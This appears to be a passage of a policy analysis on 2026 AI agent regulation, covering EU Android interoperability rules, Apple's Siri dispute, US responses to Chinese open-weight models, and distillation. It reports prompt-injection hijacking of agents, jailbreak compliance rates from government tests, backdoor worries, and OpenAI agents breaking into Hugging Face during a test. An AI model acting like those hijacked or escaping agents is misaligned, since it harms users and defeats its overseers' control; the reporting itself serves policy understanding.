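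The large companies' own agents seem to have better built-in protection. Steinberger says that people who run OpenAI's Codex inside OpenClaw also get Codex's controls, including one that checks individual actions. Google's Gemini for Mac works in an isolated window and shows the user a live preview, according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access*. These protections are a good reason for someone who never changes settings to choose a vendor's agent. But they don't show how often attacks on each product succeed, and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be safe.

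A fair comparison would give OpenClaw and a vendor's agent the same model, permissions and attacks. The best-known experiment on OpenClaw, *Agents of Chaos*, made no such comparison. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that the researchers had turned off the guardrails and given the agents administrator rights. If he is right, the study is better evidence about the risks of broad permissions than about the risks of open source.

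Later official guidance treated the problem as common to open and closed agents. In August the PCPD published a checklist for both, telling users to grant minimum rights, check where add-ons come from and keep a human in control of important decisions. The checklist draws on Chinese guidelines from July that also cover AI agents generally.

An earlier Chinese draft, from March, advised individuals to keep OpenClaw-type tools off their everyday devices and recommended running them in the cloud. This limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but it sends the user's data through another company's servers. The security reasons for the advice are sound, but it also suits Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which rent out servers for OpenClaw.

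OpenAI hired Steinberger days after the Dutch warning. On 15 February its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger would work on "the next generation of personal agents" and that OpenClaw would remain an open-source project in a foundation with OpenAI's support (Fortune, 2026). The hiring counts against the idea that closed developers used regulators to get rid of an open competitor. OpenAI gained the creator's expertise and some influence over the project. The exposed control panels are enough to explain the warnings, and there is no public sign that OpenAI or any other developer asked for them.

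### The duty to open Android

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 puts obligations on gatekeepers, companies the EU has designated as controlling access to a major platform. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must let other companies' products work, free of charge, with the same operating system features as its own products do. The gatekeeper may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of the system if it justifies them.

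Android is one of the platforms the Act covers, and about 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. The Commission found that Google reserved many of the most useful functions for its own assistant, Gemini. A user could install ChatGPT, for example, but couldn't wake it by voice as easily or have it operate her other apps. Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that this could let Google dominate AI assistants as it came to dominate search. Most people carry only one phone, so a rival assistant that works badly on it has no other good way to reach them.

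The European Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to specify what Google had to do. In April it sent Google a draft and asked for public comments by 13 May, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* (2026). It issued its final decision on 16 July. Google responded that the requirements "risk undermining vital privacy and security guardrails for millions of Europeans", according to MacRumors, and said it would keep advocating a "balanced approach".

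A user who installs an assistant to find cheap flights may tap "allow" without realising that it can now read her messages. If the assistant has poor defences, hidden instructions on a web page could make it use this access against her. Her consent also doesn't cover the friends whose messages the assistant reads. She would probably blame Google for any harm, because its name is on the operating system.

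The Commission replies that users decide which assistants to install and which features each one can use, and that European privacy and cybersecurity law still applies. Those laws may punish a company after it causes harm, but they don't show users in advance which assistants are safe. Google's objection is therefore a much stronger argument for checking assistants before they get access than for reserving that access for Google, because Gemini faces prompt injection too. In November Google also expanded Gemini for Mac so that it can operate apps and files on Apple's computers. Google evidently considers this kind of access acceptable when its own product runs on another company's system.

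### What changed between April and July

The final decision calls five features "restricted". An assistant can use them only after it has shown that it meets privacy, security and integrity standards. The table follows the list of features in the April draft.

| Feature in the April draft | What it lets an assistant do | Status in July |
|---|---|---|
| Long press of the home button | Open on top of whatever the user is viewing | Open |
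| Wake word | Respond to a spoken phrase, even with the screen off | Open |
| App data stored on the phone | Search the data of many apps in one place | Restricted |
| Proactive suggestions | Offer information before the user asks | Not listed separately |
| Context-aware intelligence | Follow what the user is doing and offer help | Restricted |
| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Open |
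| Structured integration | Carry out tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Restricted |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps as a person would | Restricted |
| Integration with Google's services | Retrieve information from Google's own apps | Not listed separately |
| System integration | Change the phone's settings | Restricted |
| Built-in models | Use AI models already installed on the phone | Open |
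| Other models | Install and run the assistant maker's own models | Open |
| Background execution | Continue working while the user does something else | Open |

*Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis from Wolters Kluwer, counts thirteen of these features in the draft and twelve in the decision, while the Commission counts eleven in the decision. In both counts, proactive suggestions are no longer a separate item. The counts differ because *Keeping the Gate* treats integration with Google's services as surviving under the name "features for access to resources". Eleven is the better count, because the Commission's list uses that name as the heading for the last three rows of the table, not as a separate feature.

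However, little seems to have disappeared. The Commission describes context-aware intelligence as including proactive suggestions, and structured integration as including access to Gmail, Calendar, Maps and several other Google apps.

The decision also extends Google's deadlines, most of which were in January 2027 in the draft. Google now has until 1 August 2027, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The draft would have required Google to supply versions of its regular progress reports for publication. The decision requires this only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for the others.

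Extra time may help engineers build the access safely, but publishing fewer reports has no obvious security benefit and makes it harder for competitors to notice that Google is stalling.

### Certification by a competitor

Google has to publish draft conditions for the restricted features by 1 February 2027, and final ones by 1 May. Developers of assistants can apply from then on and should get an answer within four weeks. The Commission says that Google and "independent third parties" will certify the assistants, and that the conditions must be objective and treat everyone alike.

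The third parties seem less independent in Wolters Kluwer's account. Google approves the organisations that may certify assistants, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices could cause serious and immediate harm. The decision doesn't specify how strong this evidence must be. An emergency power makes sense for a product that can read millions of people's messages, but Google would be using it against competitors.

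The conditions give Google a lot of discretion. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which could mean passing a published set of prompt-injection tests or making a good general impression on an inspector. It must also have "advanced reasoning capabilities". This requirement has some relevance to security, because a weak model may be easier to trick, but it could exclude a small open-weight model that runs entirely on the phone and protects privacy better than a larger hosted one.

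The restrictions don't closely match how sensitive each feature is. An uncertified assistant can use live input from the microphone, camera and screen if the user agrees, but it needs a certificate for system integration, which includes changing the screen's brightness and turning off Bluetooth. The case for restricting screen automation is stronger, since an attacker could use it to spend money or send messages. Wolters Kluwer points out that the five restricted features are almost exactly those that matter most to a competing assistant.

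The Commission had been much stricter in an earlier decision about Apple and other companies' connected devices. It said that the choice of who benefits from Article 6(7) "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It also said that the legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for refusing access but accepted only the integrity of the system. Wolters Kluwer sees a contradiction between the two decisions. It thinks the more likely explanation is that the Commission regards AI agents as riskier than connected devices. That would be a reasonable view after the OpenClaw warnings, but it doesn't explain why the gatekeeper should run the checks.

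Google asked for stronger privacy and security protection, but it isn't clear whether it proposed this scheme. The Commission says it held many technical meetings with Google and took account of comments from the company and others. The decision only partly matches Google's position. Google must still open all eleven features free of charge, including on other manufacturers' phones, and it criticised the decision the day it came out.

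Some screening would probably have happened anyway. Scott Morton notes that the April draft already let Google set eligibility criteria so that only responsible companies would get access. The July decision turned this into a formal certification system run by Google. The Commission gave Google a similar role in a second decision that day, on sharing search data. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says Google may assess whether a recipient poses serious security or data protection risks before sharing data.

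The Commission thus seems to have accepted a sound objection but given Google, a competitor, unnecessary power. An independent body could run the same tests and hear appeals, while Google supplied technical information and could still suspend an assistant briefly in an emergency. How Google uses the scheme from 2027 will determine whether it does the public more harm than good. If Google rejects well-defended rivals for vague reasons, or delays them while Gemini gains users, this part of the decision will count as regulatory capture, provided that Google's influence produced it. If Google publishes clear tests and also holds Gemini to them, users may get more choice and better security.

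### Apple's Trusted System Agent

Apple took its dispute with the Commission further on 8 June 2026, when it introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, and announced that iPhone and iPad users in the EU wouldn't get it with that year's new software. EU users could still get it on Macs. Apple had delayed its AI features in the EU once before (The Next Web, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026).

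Apple (2026) says it had designed a safe way to comply with the DMA, an intermediary called the "Trusted System Agent" that would let other companies' assistants use the same features as Siri AI. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU immediately and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. It says the Commission rejected this and every other proposal, so there was no timeline for a European launch. In Apple's view, the Commission's reading of the law would force the company to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device".

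The Commission disputes Apple's account. According to MacRumors, it says Apple failed to find a way to give rivals access that met the EU's basic privacy and security requirements, and instead asked for a blanket exemption from the duty to provide that access. Each side therefore accuses the other of failing to protect privacy. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reported the dispute the day after Apple's announcement.

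The two accounts may partly describe the same request. During the 18 months, Siri AI would have had abilities that rivals lacked, and an official could fairly call this an exemption. But "blanket" suggests that Apple wanted something broader than a delay.

An intermediary could improve security by showing the user what an assistant is about to do, passing on only the necessary data and blocking suspicious payments. But Apple would control the checks that its competitors had to pass. For access to be equal, Siri AI would have to pass the same checks, or rival assistants would have to work as quickly and reliably with the checks as Siri AI does without them. A phased introduction makes this hard to judge in advance, because the Commission would have to trust a system that Apple hasn't finished.

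Scott Morton thinks Apple's privacy argument fails altogether. She argues that users are asking for a product that reads their email, that Apple can set standards for other companies, and that Apple already uses Google's technology, since its new models are based on Gemini. The last point is the least convincing. Apple says it discards the personal data after the model has used it, so using Google's model on Apple's terms differs from giving Google's assistant free access to the phone. Setting standards is a better answer, but it still leaves the question of who checks that companies meet them.

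Apple's plans for the Mac also weaken its case. *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* notes that Apple would still launch Siri AI on the Mac, a relatively unrestricted system where other AI apps can already run. Apple could reply that a phone goes everywhere with its owner and holds more intimate data. That would justify stricter checks on phones, but it doesn't show that rival assistants can't be made safe on them.

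Apple has some reason to complain about unequal treatment. MacRumors notes that Google launched Gemini's features on Android and dealt with the law afterwards. Google can keep offering them for more than a year after the July decision before it has to give rivals equal access, while Apple asked for 18 months and got none. But Google now has binding instructions with fixed dates, whereas Apple was proposing its own plan. Apple could have launched Siri AI and waited for similar instructions, but it would have risked a separate investigation and a fine.

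iClarified's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU* (2026) reports that Cook met the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, to try to resolve Apple's dispute with the EU. The dispute continued into mid-August, when Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, contrasted Apple's repeated claim that the DMA prevented the launch with the Commission's account.

This isn't regulatory capture by the test of the four questions. Apple asked for special terms and the Commission refused them. Apple chose to delay the new Siri in Europe, though the law gave it a reason. The delay also puts pressure on the Commission, because Europeans who want the new Siri may blame the Commission for not having it.

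The refusal may still have hurt European iPhone users, who went without an assistant that people elsewhere could use, though they also avoided some attacks if Apple's fears were justified. Competitors gained little from the Commission's firmness in the meantime. Article 6(7) entitles them to the access that Apple's own services have, so they can't claim equivalent new access while Apple keeps Siri AI off European iPhones.

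## Chinese origin as a reason to restrict open models

Some American officials and companies object to models because their developers are Chinese, whereas Google and Apple objected to rival assistants because of what those assistants could do on a phone. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so a ban on Chinese models would also remove much of the open competition that American closed developers face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, pointed out this "huge overlap" in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

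### Four objections

Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises customer support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Someone could object to this for any of four reasons.

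One objection is that Airbnb guests' messages will end up in China. The same objection to DeepSeek's own app is serious, and it was the basis of Italy's order against DeepSeek. But Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and two House committees that investigated Airbnb accepted that this substantially reduces the risk. Airbnb couldn't have done this with a closed Chinese model, because only the developer would have the weights.

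Another concern is that the model carries censorship or hidden flaws, which stay in the weights wherever the model runs. A closed Chinese service could have the same faults, and its developer could add new ones at any time. A downloaded copy changes only if its owner changes it. Outsiders can also test and retrain it, though they may miss a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances.

Alibaba may also have built Qwen by distilling American models without permission. If so, it wronged the American developers, but that doesn't make Airbnb's guests less safe. The developers would have the same complaint if Alibaba had kept Qwen's weights private.

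The last concern is price. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. The committees argue that Chinese state support keeps prices low to create lasting dependence (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare the models to the Chinese company Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment.

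There is some evidence that companies depend on Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one that was embedded in a larger system. New licences also require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and the committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. But nobody in China can switch off a copy that DoorDash already has. A closed Chinese service would create more dependence, because its owner could suddenly raise the price or cut off access.

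| Objection | Closed Chinese service | Downloaded Chinese model on American servers |
|---|---|---|
| Data goes to China | Applies | Mostly disappears |
| Censorship or hidden flaws | Applies, and outsiders can examine less | Applies, but outsiders can test and retrain the model |
| Improper distillation | Applies | Applies |
| Low price and dependence | Applies, and the owner can cut off access | Applies mainly to future versions |

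None of the four is an objection to open weights themselves. The committees do raise one problem specific to openness: people can rename a model and build it into other products until nobody knows where it came from. That could happen with an American open-weight model too.

Open weights also carry a risk of misuse, whatever the developer's nationality. The committees describe attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals use such models, but an equally capable American open-weight model might have worked as well.

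### OpenAI's 2025 submission and the first bans

In March 2025, OpenAI combined several of these objections in its submission to the White House on the government's planned AI strategy. It described DeepSeek as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state and compared it with Huawei. It warned that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over users' data, and that the Chinese government could make the company manipulate its models to cause harm. OpenAI proposed that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese equipment and models that violate users' privacy or create security risks, including intellectual property theft.

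OpenAI later said it didn't want to stop people from using DeepSeek. It said the proposal would require countries that wanted American chips to keep risky Chinese technology out of their data centres.

The remedy doesn't fit the reasons well. The warning about users' data applies to DeepSeek's app, but a copy of R1 in a French data centre sends DeepSeek no data. The warning about manipulation is stronger, because DeepSeek could train a flaw into its next model and a power company that installed the update might not notice. That risk is a reason to inspect new versions carefully before using them in critical infrastructure, but it hardly justifies keeping a model out of every data centre in an allied country.

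By early February 2025, Texas, Taiwan and Australia had told public employees not to use DeepSeek on government devices. These bans were mainly a response to the app and its data practices, and they left private companies free to run the model's weights. OpenAI's submission can't have caused the bans, because they came before it.

### What the American tests found

President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directed CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate Chinese models. NIST published the first results in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

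Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around refusals, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

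CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. This matters a great deal if a school uses the model as a history tutor, but very little if a program uses it to sort delivery complaints.

Later tests suggest that Chinese models aren't inherently insecure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reports that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against that model. The model also withstood more rounds of custom attacks than other open-weight models, though fewer than American closed ones. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so these results apply to the model and not to Z.ai's service.

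GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build software attacks without stating such a purpose. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

Neither evaluation reports a deliberate backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret signal. Ordinary tests could miss one, so the concern remains. Still, the faults CAISI measured look like weak safety training, which a company can partly make up for by limiting what the model can access.

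The next major test was of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at hacking. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

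| Test | Chinese model | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with malicious requests after a jailbreak (2025) | DeepSeek R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language (2026) | GLM-5.2: 41.7% | Opus 4.8: 60.7%; GPT-5.5: 78.0%; Mythos Preview: 80.1% |
| ExploitBench score (2026) | Kimi K3: 32% | 76% on average |
| Running the attacker's own code on the target (2026) | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
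| Attacking a simulated company network (2026) | Kimi K3: step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 on average |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models managed it in six and seven. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so a criminal using the public versions of those models would get less help than the testers did. K3's safeguards didn't stop the testers at all.

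CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the DeepSeek results by saying "American AI dominates", so the department has an interest in poor results for Chinese models. But CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well, and the British institute's involvement makes the K3 results more credible.

By the autumn the situation had changed. The House committees say that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, found Z.ai's latest model to be the best at hacking of any open-weight model so far. They also cite an American developer's finding that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. That finding evidently came from Anthropic's September study of GLM-5.3, so a company's test of a competitor reached a congressional report within about two months.

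### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable models. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far, according to Feng's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026).

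A week before the weights came out, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials were again considering ways to keep Chinese models out of the United States. Its anonymous sources described four measures from 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with foreign organisations.
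- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an official warning about Chinese labs.
- The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department drafted rules that used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation had stopped all four. Some of those officials had since left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. K3 also gave supporters of restrictions a new argument.

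The hosting order might in effect have been a ban. No cloud company can guarantee that a model, Chinese or American, has no hidden flaws, so a cautious company would have stopped offering Chinese models. A hospital with its own computers could perhaps have kept using the models, while a small firm that relied on the cloud would have lost access.

The effect of an Entity List designation is less certain. Axios describes it as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. But Z.ai was already on the list in July when Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its servers, and CAISI had downloaded the same model for testing. A listing can make it hard for a Chinese developer to buy American technology, but it doesn't remove the developer's published weights from computers that already have them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to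 ban Chinese AI models* notes that an outright ban would be hard to enforce for the same reason.

The Axios report provides limited evidence about who wanted these restrictions. A source close to the administration said that leading AI labs or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source named no company, and an "ally" could be either a lab's lobbyist or a think tank that agrees with the lab.

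Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated a ban. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he hadn't been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Brockman spoke only for himself, so this doesn't rule out contacts by OpenAI's lobbyists. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, an OpenAI spokesperson said Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework. The company hadn't explained how open models would fit into that framework.

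Officials gave mixed signals over the following days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although American models had no detailed safety standards yet. He also said that companies that stole American technology by distillation could face sanctions and Entity List designations. Meanwhile, the White House defended open-weight models in general. An unpublished federal framework for reviewing new models, which Axios described in early August, states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

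### How a warning can work without a ban

Dean Ball helped write the AI Action Plan in the White House and is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. During the debate over Chinese models, he predicted on X that the administration would eventually decide its best strategy was to create regulatory risk around them. According to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*, Ball argued that this had partly happened already, because several agencies, including the Pentagon, had blocked their staff from using Chinese AI and regulated companies had noticed.

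Ball was describing soft law, like the official warnings about OpenClaw. For example, suppose a regional bank wants to run Qwen on its own servers to summarise customers' calls. Doing so would save $200,000 a year compared with an American closed model, and no law forbids it. But the bank's risk officer reads that the Treasury may impose sanctions on Chinese AI companies and that the Pentagon keeps its staff away from their models. She doesn't know whether sanctions would affect a copy the bank already has.

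She rejects Qwen because hardly anybody will notice the missing $200,000, whereas if she approved it and a bank examiner objected, she would have to justify the decision and perhaps replace the model in a hurry. At a hospital, a question on an insurer's form about Chinese software might be enough to lead to the same decision.

The risk officer hasn't found anything wrong with Qwen, and she may not know which of the four objections worries the government. A warning about an app's data practices could lead her to reject a model that sends no data anywhere. So could a warning about distillation, even though distillation doesn't endanger the bank's customers. Vague warnings therefore tend to discourage more uses than the evidence supports. They are also hard to challenge, because a company may have no formal rule to contest in court.

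A specific warning is more useful. If CAISI reports that attackers can easily hijack a particular model, the bank can keep that model away from email and still use it for summaries.

David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House from outside, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture that would benefit OpenAI. Sacks had already accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Ball replied that the post hadn't recommended "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI". Emil Michael, under secretary of defence, sided with Sacks and said the agencies' bans on employee use had come about through a "democratic process".

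Ball's clarification is consistent with the original post, since people often predict things they don't want. Sacks was right that OpenAI would gain if the prediction came true, but that doesn't make the prediction a request. The word "ill-justified" leaves open whether Ball would support warnings backed by better evidence. Michael's point seems fair, because the Pentagon is entitled to choose software for its own staff, but banks may still take that choice as a signal.

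Official warnings don't seem to have deterred less heavily regulated companies much. DoorDash told the House committees that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 each to run. It is unknown how many banks or hospitals have turned down a Chinese model because of the warnings.

In November the administration was considering making companies such as Airbnb announce on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. The aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Three people described the plan to Reuters, but it wasn't clear whether it was gaining support.

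Disclosure can help customers if it answers a question they have. A notice such as "this assistant uses Qwen on servers in Virginia, and Alibaba receives no data" would give guests useful information about privacy. If the notice said only "this company uses Chinese AI," it would probably suggest that guests' messages go to China, which is false in Airbnb's case.

### The dispute over distillation

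The US government has done more about distillation than about any of the other objections. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, issued a memo promising to act against foreign companies that exploit American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In July Kratsios distinguished legitimate distillation, which produces smaller and cheaper models, from "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology. Officials accused Moonshot of using the covert kind to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

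Three security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, gave the fullest official account in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They described how the companies hid their identity by sending requests through middlemen known as "transfer stations", which get around American developers' bans on Chinese customers. Teams of engineers also shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and their software switched to another route when a developer blocked one.

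Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and more than six months after R1. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets people build on them. These problems don't disprove the main charge, but they are a reason to want to see the underlying evidence.

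The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. This is harder to prove than that distillation happened, because the number of tokens extracted doesn't show how good the models would have been without them. Even with distillation, Moonshot would have needed engineers, chips and ordinary training data to build K3.

Whether distillation is theft is also debatable. American copyright generally doesn't cover text that a machine wrote without a human author, so a chatbot's answers may not be anyone's property under copyright law. American developers also trained on other people's writing without asking, which is why The New York Times sued OpenAI. The developers' best complaint is therefore about fraud and broken agreements, since lying about who you are to open an account is clearly wrong and breaking a developer's terms of use may be a breach of contract.

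The advisory's three main recommendations are for American AI companies, not for users of Chinese models. It recommends that developers detect suspicious accounts, share information with one another and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. These remedies are narrower than banning a model, but looking harder for distillation means monitoring customers more closely, and an innocent researcher who sends thousands of similar questions might get worse answers without knowing why.

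Restricting the use of downloaded weights would be a poor punishment for distillation, and sanctions on the developer would be better targeted. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing, so a ban would cost Alibaba little income at first, while Airbnb would have to find a replacement. Supporters of open models also fear that broad rules against distillation would affect developers who trained their models independently, because it is hard to prove that a model was not distilled.

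### What the United States had adopted by December 2026

On 15 November the Commerce Department's export control office, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. American export rules already limited shipments of these chips to China, but a Chinese developer could still rent time on them in another country's data centre. The rule is meant to close this gap by making the controls on remote access more like those on physical shipments. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency settles the final text.

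BIS's announcement mentions chips and servers but not model weights, so an American hospital can keep its copy of Qwen. The rule is more likely to affect Alibaba's next model. If Alibaba can't rent the best chips abroad, that model may come later or be weaker, whether or not its weights are published. The effect may be limited, because Chinese hardware is improving. Feng reports that computing systems built on Alibaba's and Huawei's own chips could already run K3.

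Five days later the House committees published their report, which cautions American companies against using Chinese open-weight models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). But its first group of recommendations is to "Build the American Alternative", and the two chairmen want the United States to produce competitive open-weight models of its own. This remedy addresses dependence on China without requiring anyone to use a closed model.

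| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Limits private use of downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on DeepSeek on government devices | In force in several places | No |
| Order making hosts liable for Chinese models | Stopped in 2025 | Would have, for cloud hosts |
| Supply chain rules against Chinese open models | Stopped in 2025 | Probably would have |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened in July 2026 | Depends on the terms |
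| Advisory on distillation | Published in September 2026 | No |
| Rule on remote access to chips | Issued in November 2026 | No |
| Compulsory disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | No, but would discourage it |

The federal government does not appear to have adopted any rule that stops private American companies from running Chinese open-weight models. The known delay to a leading Chinese model occurred because Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. If Beijing restricts foreign access to China's best models, it could do more to keep future ones out of American companies than Washington has done so far.

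The chip rule matches a company's request more closely than any other measure that took effect. Amodei has publicly argued for strict controls on chip exports since at least January 2025, and Anthropic has lobbied on the subject. But the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and officials had an obvious reason to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls. The United States would probably have adopted some version of the rule without Anthropic. Whether the rule benefits the public depends on how much it slows Chinese military uses of AI compared with how much it harms chipmakers, foreign data centres and the people who use Chinese open models.

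The distillation advisory also gave American developers something they wanted, since OpenAI had warned policymakers about distillation. The agencies may have relied heavily on the developers for evidence, because the developers hold the logs. But the advisory does not directly burden anyone who uses a Chinese model, and the public has some interest in stopping fraud. The case for regulatory capture would be stronger if officials used the advisory to justify restricting the models themselves.

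The proposals to ban or burden Chinese open models are the strongest evidence that companies may have sought regulatory capture, but officials stopped them in 2025 and had not adopted them by late November 2026. An anonymous source described repeated approaches by labs or their allies, but that account does not establish who asked for what. Records of those meetings, or early drafts of the Commerce Department's supply chain rules, could show whether the idea came from a company or from the department.

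## The July 2026 open-weights letter and the interests behind it

While officials in Washington discussed restricting Chinese models after the release of Kimi K3, 25 companies and organisations signed an open letter defending open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, never mentions China. It presents open models as a source of American strength and urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". According to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. Anthropic refused to sign, and Amodei published a reply three days later. Both sides had a financial interest in the outcome, and they agreed on more than their public dispute suggested.

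### What the signatories claim

Their first claim is that a startup or university can build on an advanced open model without training its own or paying a leading developer's prices for every task. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, use Chinese models without paying the developers. The largest models still need expensive hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running that model on a desk, but doing so takes two Apple computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Most small firms would probably rent a hosted copy.

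The signatories also claim that open weights increase competition among model developers, chipmakers, cloud companies and app makers, and give customers more control. A customer can keep its data, adapt the model and move it to another host. Amodei accepts these points, including that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases".

The letter's fourth claim is that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and respond to intrusions, and open models give that ability to many teams at once. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's escaped agent. But attackers can download the same model, and a security team with vetted access to a closed model might not need public weights. The claim requires evidence that wide release helps defenders more than attackers, and the letter contains none.

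Finally, the signatories say that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. They argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure", and that many researchers can examine and strengthen an open model. They therefore want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" instead of "assuming that closed systems are safer by default". The signatories are right to object to that assumption, since closed models have failed too. But waiting for demonstrated harm, while reasonable for spam, is a bad policy for biological weapons, because the first demonstrated harm could be an epidemic.

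The letter also concedes that, once released, "the weights are beyond the original developer's control", and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories conclude only that governments shouldn't prohibit open weights. Someone could accept the whole argument and still want developers to test the most dangerous models before release, or to delay publishing them.

### The comparison with open-source software

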